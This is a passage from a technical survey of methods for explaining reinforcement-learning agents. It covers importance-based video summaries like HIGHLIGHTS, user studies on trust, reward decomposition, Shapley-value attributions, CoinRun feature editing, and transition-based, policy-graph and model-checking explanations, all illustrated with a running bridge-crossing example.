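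Because these simulations are slow, the same work relates their results to quicker measures of criticality, though the relationship is often noisy. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that its quick measure had significant limits as a predictor of the real loss, but that the statistical link was clear enough to produce a usable warning. The warning is a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of losing more than a chosen amount of reward becomes too high. Even the simulations give zero at B, because the agent has only one action there, so choosing at random changes nothing. The analyst needs the probability of a fall to find the danger there.

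### Reward scale and actions seldom tried

Doubling every reward in the bridge task doubles the gap at S from 2.7 to 5.4. This doesn't affect a method that only ranks one agent's states, because all the gaps double, but more states now exceed a fixed threshold like t. Comparing gap sizes between agents trained on different rewards is meaningless without a common scale. Adding a penalty of 1 per step to the original rewards, which a designer might do to make the robot finish sooner, lowers the gap from 2.7 to 1.9, because the detour takes one more step. If the designers clip rewards as in the Atari work, a 10-point food pellet in Pac-Man contributes as much to the gaps as a 200-point ghost.

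A more serious problem is that the gap depends on Q-values for actions the agent has avoided. Suppose the robot's Q-table starts at zero, and the robot learns the detour's value of 8.1 before it ever goes left. The gap at S is then 8.1, which is three times the correct figure and contains no information about the bridge. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a correct value for B, the gap is still 4.6 after the robot has gone left ten times. The entry for "left" takes 29 tries to come within 5 per cent of its correct value, and a robot that has learned to prefer the detour has little reason to go left that often.

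High starting values, like those of two of the Frogger agents, mislead in the other direction. Best-minus-worst is especially sensitive to low starting values, because the action with the lowest Q-value is often one the agent has rarely taken. An explanation should therefore give the number of tries alongside the gap, as it should alongside a transition probability. A later section covers other ways a value network can be wrong.

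### From gaps to video clips

A list of important states isn't much use to someone who can't read the state descriptions. HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir built on the best-minus-worst gap, turns it into a short video summary. With the settings from their experiments, it works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent in a simulator and keep its latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. At each step, compute the importance of the present state from the agent's Q-values.
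3. If the summary holds fewer than five clips, start a new one for this state. If it is full, start one only if this state is more important than the least important state in the summary, and delete that state's clip.
4. Let the agent take ten more steps, then save the 40 states in memory as the clip. It shows 29 states before the important one and ten after.
5. Consider no further state until 50 steps after the one that started the clip.
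6. Continue through 50 simulated games.

The viewer sees 200 states out of 50 games. The pause in step 5 stops clips from overlapping. But if a fairly important state starts a clip and a much more important one follows 20 steps later, the second falls outside the clip and can't start its own.

The five most important states may also be near-copies of one another, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. In step 3, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead finds the clip whose important state is most similar to the new one and compares importance with that clip alone. A less important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar but more important state replaces it. The variant needs a measure of distance between states, such as the straight-line distance between their lists of features.

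*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) looks for important states by generating Atari screens that make the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values as large as possible. In Name This Game, a diving game, the generated screen shows the player near the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, it shows enemies closing in from both sides while the player's health is low. These screens can reveal situations that a few games of normal play would miss, though a generated screen may be one that the game never produces.

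Clips are limited as explanations because they show only what the agent did. If HIGHLIGHTS summarised the robot that always takes the detour, it would correctly rank S as the most important state, and the clip would show the robot turning right and walking to the goal. The bridge is the reason the choice matters, but the robot would never cross it in the clip.

### What viewers learned from the Pac-Man clips

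Amir and Amir tested whether their clips help people recognise a good agent. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

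The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. A viewer who chose correctly half the time with random clips would therefore do so about 70 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when participants compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The first clips misled participants comparing the weakest agent with the strongest, probably because the strongest took more risks early on and looked reckless.

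In the second experiment, with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, making the odds of a correct choice about three times as high. The diverse variant made them about five times as high as random clips did. The diverse variant did significantly better than plain HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents. Many viewers of that pair mentioned a clip of the weaker agent being eaten.

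In the first experiment, viewers comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people can't account for what a short summary leaves out.

These are good results for a formula that needs only Q-values, but choosing the better of two players is a fairly easy test of understanding, because the viewer doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next or know why. Sequeira and Gervasio, who built their Frogger summaries on the HIGHLIGHTS approach, asked viewers to judge what each agent could and couldn't do. Clips of only good moments or only bad ones gave viewers wrong expectations. Clips of both frequently and rarely visited states, which are chosen using visit counts rather than Q-values, gave a more accurate picture of general ability.

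### Critical states and trust

An agent's importance scores are only as accurate as its Q-values. Amir and Amir treat this as a defect, since a poorly trained agent may overlook states that people would consider important. Huang and colleagues use these errors to help people judge whether to trust an agent. For example, passengers should know before getting into a self-driving car if it doesn't rate a red light as critical, or if it rates an empty road as critical.

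They first tested how people react to such errors in the video game Pong, with critical states chosen by hand rather than taken from a trained agent. The 72 participants were split into six groups. Five saw a set of critical states that was either correct or contained one kind of error, and the sixth was told only that the policy wins 95 per cent of the time. A wrong action in a critical state reduced trust sharply. A missing or wrongly included critical state did not significantly change the trust people reported. Almost half of those who saw the correct set would have taken control in the critical situations, even though they had just watched the policy handle similar ones well.

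The main study used two trained policies for steering a car on a simulated highway. (Sequeira and Gervasio's summary of it wrongly places the two policies in Pong.) One policy trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other trained for 3,000 and crashed only slightly more often, once every 640, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy, kept the 10 per cent of states with the largest best-minus-average gap, sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each group.

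Sixty participants saw both policies through either these ten critical states, ten randomly chosen states or a minute of continuous driving. They then said whether they would take control in nine new situations. Those who had seen the critical states chose to take over significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups did not. The critical-states group also reported more trust in the better policy, but not significantly more. They were less inclined to take over from either policy, so the display raised trust in the worse policy too, though by less.

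Huang and colleagues don't settle what to do with a policy that performs well but has strange critical states. They lean towards distrusting it because they think it will probably fail in situations unlike its training. That is plausible, but a strange critical state could also come from an inaccurate Q-value for an action the policy never takes, in which case the driving may be fine.

More recent work tends to compare new methods with summaries like these. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which develops written summaries of a policy, uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares fixed summaries with a system called ASQ-IT in a debugging task that also involves highway driving. ASQ-IT lets users describe the behaviour they want to see and finds matching clips in the agent's recorded play. With a robot that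 sometimes takes the bridge, a user could ask to see every crossing, even though HIGHLIGHTS would rank B last because its gap is zero.

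## Splitting a value by type of reward and by input feature

The action gap at S is 2.7, but that number doesn't show what makes the detour better. An equal gap could come from a safer route, a quicker one or a bonus along the way. Researchers have broken values into readable parts in two main ways. Some separate the kinds of reward that add up to the value. Others divide the value among the features of the present state, such as the weather or the robot's position. (A later section splits a value by future state instead.)

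### One Q-function per type of reward

Designers often build a reward from several meaningful amounts and give the agent only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give it the separate amounts, and the agent learns one Q-function for each type of reward i:

Qᵢ(s, a) = the value of Q(s, a) when only rewards of type i count

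Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the bridge robot also pays an energy cost of 1 per step. Its Q-values at S then split as follows:

| Reward type | Left | Right | Right − left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7.2 | 8.1 | +0.9 |
| River | −1.8 | 0 | +1.8 |
| Energy | −1.9 | −2.71 | −0.81 |
| Total | 3.5 | 5.39 | +1.89 |

The last column lists the reasons for and against the detour. The same split helps at B, where the action gap is zero. Ignoring energy, V(B) = 6 splits into 8 for the goal and −2 for the river, which makes the danger visible. The −2 still doesn't show how likely a fall is or how large its penalty would be.

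Each part can also be the net of a gain and a loss. In the goal row, the detour scores 0.9 higher because it gains 1.8 from arriving for certain and loses 0.9 from arriving a step later. The table shows only the net figure, so a reader might conclude that energy is the detour's only drawback.

### The smallest set of reasons

Some agents have many types of reward. The reward for OpenAI's Dota 2 agent had more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. For the detour, it works like this:

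1. Add up the disadvantages. Here there is only energy, so the total is 0.81.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is larger than that. Either "goal" or "river" would do alone, and the rule prefers the larger, so the set is "river".
3. Remove the smallest advantage from that set and find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left. Nothing is left here, so "energy" is enough.

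The explanation is that the robot goes right because avoiding the river outweighs the extra energy use. If the penalty per step were 3 instead of 1, the disadvantage would be 2.43. The advantage of avoiding the river, 1.8, would no longer outweigh it alone, so the explanation would have to include both advantages, which total 2.7.

### Why the parts must describe one policy

Each Qᵢ is an average over what happens after the action. The parts add up to Q only if they all average over the same futures, so they must all evaluate the same policy.

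An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, breaks this rule. It was designed for faster learning rather than explanation, and it updates each Qᵢ as if reward i were the only one. At S, the energy part then uses the value of going left, −1.9, while the goal and river parts use the values of going right, 8.1 and 0. These add up to 6.2, but no route combines the bridge's lower energy use with the detour's safety, and the best route is worth only 5.39. A robot choosing between moving to S and moving to a place worth 5.8 would pick S and do worse.

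SARSA, another standard algorithm, has a milder version of the problem. It evaluates the policy that the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves. If the robot explores by going left on 5 per cent of its visits to S, the river part of V(S) is −0.09, although the trained robot never goes near the bridge.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid both errors with a variant of Q-learning. After each step, it finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state and uses that action to update every part:

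Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α ( rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a⁺) − Qᵢ(s, a) )

When the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each part provably converges to its correct value for the optimal policy. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version.

Cliffworld is a grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster, and it is small enough to compute the correct values for each type of reward exactly. In this grid, that version learned these values with almost no error, while those of the hybrid reward architecture stayed far off. The hybrid agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. It avoided the treasure because taking it ends the episode, and its separate values showed that the gold part, which ignored the treasure, still predicted that the agent would go back for gold.

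In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation, the researchers found that shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, governed almost all of a successful agent's decisions. The crash penalty hardly mattered, even close to the landing pad. They also noticed large positive values for rewards that can only be negative, and traced these to small early errors that the training procedure had amplified. A single total value would probably have hidden this problem. These findings are useful for developers, but they come from the researchers' own case studies, which involved no outside users.

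### A study with 124 non-experts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge, Juozapaitis and colleagues tested whether the split helps ordinary people. None of their 124 participants at Oregon State University were computer science majors or had taken an AI course, though 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

The researchers built a simple game of this kind. At each decision point, the agent must attack an object, such as a tank, a fort or a town, in one of four quadrants. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are harmed. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent learned six Q-functions, with one for damage and one for destruction for each of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

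Each participant had one of four displays:

- **Control:** the map, the agent's action and the score.
- **Saliency:** the same, plus maps highlighting the objects that most affected the agent's Q-values. To make them, the researchers altered one property at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much each Qᵢ changed.
- **Rewards:** the control display, plus a bar for each Qᵢ of each action.
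- **Everything:** saliency maps and reward bars together.

At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and the explanation. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions with a rubric.

The "everything" group described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither reward bars nor saliency maps alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

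Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. This is a modest result, since the bars show this almost directly. More impressively, eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking friends even when it was attacking an enemy. This happened because the agent was trained with SARSA, so its values reflected the random attacks it made during training. The bars exposed this error in the agent's estimates, but most participants who saw them missed it.

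Predictions didn't improve over the session with any display, and no display was best throughout. At two decision points where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Everyone in the rewards group was wrong at one of these points, where the key factor was the agent's own health, which the reward bars didn't show.

At three other points, the "everything" group predicted worst and the control group best. Control participants often used a simple rule, such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health", which happened to work. Participants with both displays tried to account for all the information, and some complained of confusion. Having both displays also added more time at every decision point than the sum of what each display added alone. The "everything" group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for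 the other three groups combined.

People can therefore learn to describe an agent better without learning to predict its actions. One likely reason is that the bars explain a decision the agent has already made, while a prediction requires knowing how the bars will change in a new state, which depends on that state's features.

### Which feature matters most?

An early method measures how much the value would change if one feature were different. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) described it in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, as part of their work on an assistant to train power-plant operators. The assistant recommended actions from a Markov decision process that they had already solved. In a first experiment, trainees learned better with expert-written explanations. The team noticed that these explanations always started from one relevant variable, and looked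 for a way to find that variable automatically.

One way to find the most relevant variable in the current state is to change each variable in turn to each of its other possible values, keep the rest fixed, and record the largest resulting change in V. The variable with the largest change is the most relevant. An alternative rule uses how often the best action changes instead. In 30 plant states, the results mostly agreed with an expert's choices, and the rule based on V was more specific.

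The method needs features that mean something to a person. It also needs an exact model of the task, as *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) points out. An agent that learns from screen images has neither such features nor such a model.

Changing one variable at a time can also miss variables that matter. Suppose the bridge always holds in dry weather, and a reinforced bridge holds in any weather. On a dry day with a reinforced bridge, V(B) is 10. It stays at 10 if only the weather changes or only the reinforcement is removed, so both variables count as irrelevant under the rule, even though changing both would lower V(B) to −10.

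### Shapley values

Shapley values solve this by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Let v(C) be the quantity to explain when only the features in a set C are known. With n features, the share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(C and j) − v(C) )

where the sum runs over every set C of the other features and |C| is the number of features in it. This is the average change when feature j becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. With two features there are two orders, so the share is the average of two changes.

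Suppose half of all days are dry and, independently, half of all bridges are reinforced. With neither feature known, the expected value at B is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. Knowing either feature raises it to 10, and then knowing the other adds nothing. Each feature's share is therefore (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, and the two shares add up to the full rise from 5 to 10.

Shapley proved that this rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total change, features with identical effects must get equal shares, and a feature with no effect must get zero. When a value is the sum of several parts, a feature's share of the value must also equal the sum of its shares of the parts. Because of this last condition, a value can be split by type of reward and by input feature at the same time. For example, the weather's share, 2.5, consists of 1.25 through the goal reward and 1.25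 through the river penalty.

### The estimate, the action and the return

The formula leaves open what v should measure. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three possibilities:

- **Behaviour:** the probability that the agent takes a certain action.
- **Outcome:** the return the agent would get if it had to act in this state knowing only some features, but knew everything in all other states.
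- **Prediction:** the estimate of V that someone would make from the known features.

When a feature is unknown, they average over the states that the agent actually visits and that match the known features.

One example is a self-driving vehicle that reads road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and shows a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each turn and 10 for reaching the destination, with no discounting. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a right turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the episode. The vehicle follows the signs, so it visits each junction once per trip.

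In this case direction and distance always get equal shares, because either one is enough to identify the junction:

| Junction | Quantity | Neither known | One or both known | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Value estimate | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
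| Second | Return | 4 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Second | Value estimate | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the same features have a positive share in the agent's behavior, because the sign makes a right turn more likely. Their share in the return is zero, because a left turn would do just as well. Their share in the value estimate is negative, because the sign shows that the vehicle still has two turns to make, each with a penalty. At the second junction, the sign matters a great deal to the return, because a vehicle that couldn't read it would go off the map half the time.

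The difference is even clearer in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. An agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so every state has value 0 and no feature has any share in the estimate. But Beechey and colleagues found that when the opponent had two in a row and the agent had to block, the opponent's two marks had the largest shares in the outcome.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function. By this account, they explained the value estimate, and their results shouldn't be read as reasons for the agent's actions. For this report, this is the most important distinction in the work on features, because a stored value function makes the estimate the easiest of the three to explain.

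Shapley values are also easy to misread. Beechey and colleagues report that in an earlier paper they had swapped the contributions of two coordinates and still given them a plausible interpretation. The shares also don't show causes. Averaging them doesn't summarize the whole policy, because the average share in the value estimate, over the states the agent visits, is always zero. In the road example, −0.25 and +0.25 cancel. Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, argue more generally that scoring the inputs at a single moment isn't enough to explain a sequence of decisions, and propose methods for such sequences.

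### Inside the value network of CoinRun

A single pixel of an image means little to a person, so *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) divides the value among features inside the network. The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward, so V is roughly the probability of completing the level, slightly discounted for time.

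The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that raises the activity of a hidden layer from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each part contributes to V along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the actual value and the value at zero activity. The researchers grouped the contributions into a few features and identified each feature by looking at the images that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

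The trained agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually see why. In one case, a passing enemy hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped too far. The value also briefly rose from 95 to 98 per cent when the network mistook a background shape for a coin. It briefly fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, but neither error changed what the agent did.

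To test their interpretation, they edited the network so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature, and did the same in a separate copy for enemies moving left. Each version played 10,000 levels:

| Version | Failures from buzzsaws | From enemies moving left | From enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
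| Without left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible picture. A critic's values normally don't affect a trained agent's actions, but here one network computed both the value and the policy from the same hidden layers. The researchers found the features through the value, and the failures show that the policy used them too.

The explanation was still incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail in 32.2 per cent of levels. The edit increased these failures by only about two-fifths as much, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Some contributions also had the wrong sign, so that a buzzsaw appeared to raise the value. The researchers suspect that this happens when features tend to appear together. If coins and long walls both mark the end of a level,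 a network can add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall, and get the same total as if it had added 1 per cent for each.

The method also depended on varied training. With only 100 training levels, the researchers could make sense of few of the network's features.

### States that never occur

The main objection to all these methods is that removing or changing a feature can create a state that never occurs. If an analyst hides the direction on the first road sign by replacing it with directions from other signs, one result is "left, 10 miles". No such sign exists, so training gives no reason to trust the value a network assigns to that state.

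Beechey and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over states that match the known features. But a feature can then get credit even if the agent ignores it. A vehicle that reads only the direction gets the same shares as one that uses both features, 0.25 each, because direction and distance always go together on real signs. Filling in the direction independently gives the correct shares for the direction-only vehicle, 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, because it includes the sign that doesn't exist, where that vehicle would turn left.

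The choice depends on the question. Averaging over real states shows which information is associated with the agent's action or value. Changing features independently tests what the agent's program computes, which is closer to faithfulness, but the answer may depend on arbitrary outputs. Beechey and colleagues prefer real states, partly because neural networks tend to use every feature a little, so a share of exactly zero is rarely correct anyway. Their approach requires a calculation for every set of features and knowledge of how often the agent visits each state, which must be estimated in a large task. Their Minesweeper example has 16 squares, giving 65,536 sets, and is near the limit for exact results. They outline a sampling method for larger tasks but don't test it.

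Another option is to hide features during training so that the agent learns to act without them, but this changes the agent that the analyst wanted to explain. Replacing a feature with a blank only after training doesn't help, because the agent hasn't learned to treat blanks as missing information. Integrated gradients have a similar weakness, since their baseline, a hidden layer with no activity, may never occur in play.

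Hilton and colleagues' editing test is less vulnerable to the objection because the edited agent played ordinary levels and the researchers counted its collisions, instead of relying on the network's output for an altered picture. Such a test needs a simulator and a feature that someone has already identified, so it can check an explanation but can't easily produce one.

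## Using transition probabilities to say what the agent's actions lead to

The transition function gives the probability of a fall, which the river's −2 in V(B) does not show. But it covers only a single step, and people usually want to know what the agent's behaviour leads to over many steps.

### From one step to many

To look further ahead, we average P over the policy's choices. This leaves a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one:

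P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

For the robot that tosses a fair coin at S, the chain leads from S to B or D1 with probability 0.5 each. The other states offer only one action, so their transition probabilities are the same as in the task's table. The goal and the river lead back to themselves with probability 1, which keeps the chain defined after the episode ends.

Let dₙ(s) be the probability that the robot is in state s after n steps. Each further step spreads this probability along the chain:

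dₙ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ dₙ(s) P_π(s′ | s)

| Steps | S | B | D1 | D2 | Goal | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The table depends on the policy. For example, a robot that always goes right has probability 0 of being at the goal after two steps and probability 1 after three.

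Reachability is the probability of ever getting to a chosen state, with no time limit. Call it h(s). It is 1 at the chosen state and 0 wherever the chain can't get there. Everywhere else,

h(s) = Σₛ′ P_π(s′ | s) h(s′)

With the goal as the chosen state, h(B) is 0.8, h(D1) and h(D2) are 1, and h(S) is 0.9 for the coin-tossing robot.

The equation is most useful when the chain has loops. Suppose a strong wind turns the robot back from the bridge to S half the time, so that "forward" leads to the goal with probability 0.4, to the river with 0.1 and to S with 0.5. A robot that always goes left has a 40 per cent chance of being at the goal after two steps, 60 per cent after four and 70 per cent after six. Solving h = 0.4 + 0.5h gives the limit, 0.8, directly. We must also set h to 0 wherever the target is out of reach, because the equation alone may not determine h there. For a robot that walks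 back and forth between S and B forever, it requires only that h(S) = h(B), so any number would work for both.

The equation for reachability, the probability of reaching a target state, is a Bellman equation, because reachability is the value function of a task with γ = 1 and a single reward of 1 for arriving at the target.

### Comparing the chosen action with the user's alternative

People who ask why the robot went right often have another route in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed simulating both routes. Their method takes the trained agent's Q-values, a transition model (learned separately if no exact one exists) and a question such as "Why don't you go left?". It turns the question into a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggests.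 At S, the bonus for going left must exceed 2.7. The bonus fades with distance from the present state, so the simulated agent follows the suggestion for a while and then returns to its own policy.

The method runs both policies through the transition model for a fixed number of steps. It translates the results into terms people know, such as "next to a trap", and puts them into a sentence template. The contrastive version lists only the consequences that one policy has and the other lacks. (These futures come from a model run after training, and a later section compares them with the ones the agent learned from.)

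The explanation depends heavily on how the simulation treats chance. One option in the paper is to follow the most likely transition at every step. On the bridge, the most likely transition is a safe crossing, so the simulated robot reaches the goal in two steps by going left and in three by going right. The explanation would then omit the risk of falling, which is the only reason to take the detour. The paper's other option, building a Markov chain, keeps the 20 per cent chance of a fall.

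Van der Waa and colleagues showed pairs of example explanations to 82 people, for a small grid world with traps and a monster, and asked which one in each pair helped them more. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of its next action, and they tended to prefer explanations with ample information. The task was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions look trivial. The study also measured people's preferences, which may not reflect how well they understood the explanations.

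The preference for ample information is in tension with contrastive explanation, which is meant to say less. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete and contrastive explanations of a policy in a user study. Complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. To use a contrastive explanation, the reader has to keep the other policy in mind.

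Showing several futures also keeps the risk visible. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay present the most probable, the best and the worst sequence of k steps from the present state under the agent's policy. Finding the exact best and worst sequences is computationally hard, so they approximate them by training two more agents to act as the environment. One chooses transitions that help the original agent, and the other chooses ones that harm it. They tested this on a slippery frozen lake with holes and on a group of drones in wind, and report that the approximations were accurate.

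For the left-going robot, the best and most probable futures both end at the goal, and the worst ends in the river. These three futures would be the same if the bridge failed only once in a million crossings, so the display should also show their probabilities. The exact version allows a cut-off that removes transitions far less likely than the most likely one. But a fall is a quarter as likely as a safe crossing, so a cut-off of 0.3 would remove the fall into the river.

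### Scoring an action by what holds later

A related method puts a number on each action in a recorded episode. In *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023) start from a condition that is either true or false in each state, such as "the agent is in a hole". They also need the agent's policy, which has to be deterministic, and the transition function. The score of action a in state s is

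(probability that the condition holds k steps after a) − (average of the same probability over the other actions)

where the agent follows its policy during those k steps. A positive score means that the action made the condition more likely than the alternatives would have.

The choice of k can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose the condition is "at the goal" and the robot chooses to go right. One step after that choice, the robot is at D2, while a robot that went left would be at the goal with probability 0.8, so the score is −0.8. One step later, the robot that went right is at the goal, and the score is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. By default, the method sets k to the length of the recorded episode.

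In one frozen-lake episode that ended in a hole, the five actions scored −0.32, 0.32, −0.26, −0.29 and −0.12. The only positive score was for the second action, a move left that gave the agent at least a 60 per cent chance of falling into a nearby hole. A viewer who looked only at the final move would have blamed the wrong action.

The exact calculation is also computationally hard, and the computation it needs can rise steeply with k. Saulières and colleagues therefore tried treating the last few transitions as certain, always using the most likely one. With episodes of five steps, fixing the last four transitions cut the average time from 28 seconds to 0.8 in the drone task and from 22 to 0.3 in the board game Connect Four. On average, the approximations picked the same most important action as the exact calculation in 87 per cent of frozen-lake episodes, 88 per cent of drone episodes and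 76 per cent of Connect Four games.

The reported similarity between exact and approximate scores is at least 0.918, but this makes the approximation look more accurate than it is, because the measure compares the error with the largest one possible, where every score is wrong by 2. A similarity of 0.918 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.16 per action, half the size of the score that stood out above. The approximation also treats the bridge as certain to hold if a dangerous crossing falls within the last few steps.

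The method assumes that the transition probabilities P are known. In Connect Four, P depends on how the opponent plays, so the approximation used a second trained player's moves as the most likely transitions.

### Graphs built from observed behaviour

A policy graph needs no access to the agent's program. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, build one from a record of what the agent did. An analyst first chooses the features that describe a situation, such as what the agent is holding and whether a pot is ready. All states with the same description become one abstract state and one node of the graph. Each edge carries the share of visits on which the agent took a certain action and arrived at a certain next node. (In other graphs, covered later, value determines the nodes.)

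The analyst then proposes what the researchers call desires. The agent fulfils the desire "deliver soup", for example, by using the serving counter while facing it with soup in hand. The agent's "intention" in a state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire, summed over all paths through the graph, which makes it a reachability probability. The method attributes an intention to the agent only in states where this probability reaches a commitment threshold, which the analyst also sets.

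The explanations are evaluated on interpretability, the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention, and reliability, the average probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the method has attributed it. For a robot that always goes left, with reaching the goal as the desire, a threshold of 0.5 gives an explanation at both S and B, with a reliability of 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 gives no explanation.

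Tests of the method used Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, and covered 1,500 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps. In one kitchen layout, with a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to one agent 77 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 91 per cent. In another layout, it attributed an intention to agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15 per cent of the time. Periods without an attributed intention can be useful to examine. In one run, the graph contained no explanation for about 80 steps, and a closer look showed that the agent was stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate.

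How well the graph fits the agent depends on how the states are described. One way to check the fit is to build a second agent that picks its actions from the graph and compare its score with the original's. For an agent whose team averaged 251 points in one layout, the scores differed by about 61 points with the simplest description and by about 7 when the description also included the partner's position and what the partner was holding.

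The word "intention" is the weak point, because a high probability of reaching an outcome doesn't show that the agent's choices made it likely. Suppose the bridge fails six times in ten, and someone lists "end up in the river" among the possible desires. A robot that always goes left has a 60 per cent chance of fulfilling that desire, which is enough to count as an intention at a threshold of 0.5, whatever its designers rewarded. The Overcooked tests included an agent that moved at random, and it too reached a high reliability in the few states where random moves usually led to a desired result. It spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in those states.

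### Model checking and the intention-quotient

One can separate the agent's part from the environment's by comparing the agent's policy with the best and worst possible policies. Probabilistic model checking makes this practical. It takes a formal model of the task, a policy and a precisely stated property, such as "reaches the goal within two steps", and computes the probability that the property holds from each state. For the coin-tossing robot starting at S, this probability is 0.4. The software can also find the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, without being given a policy, by taking the maximum or minimum over actions instead of averaging over them according to the policy.

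Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use these numbers to analyse accidents. For a harmful event, they define

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where each term is the probability of reaching the event from the present state. The quotient is 1 for an agent that does as much as any policy could to bring the event about, and 0 for one that does as much as possible to avoid it. For a sequence of states, they average the quotients and give more weight to states with a larger scope. In their tests, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the average scope is at least 0.5.

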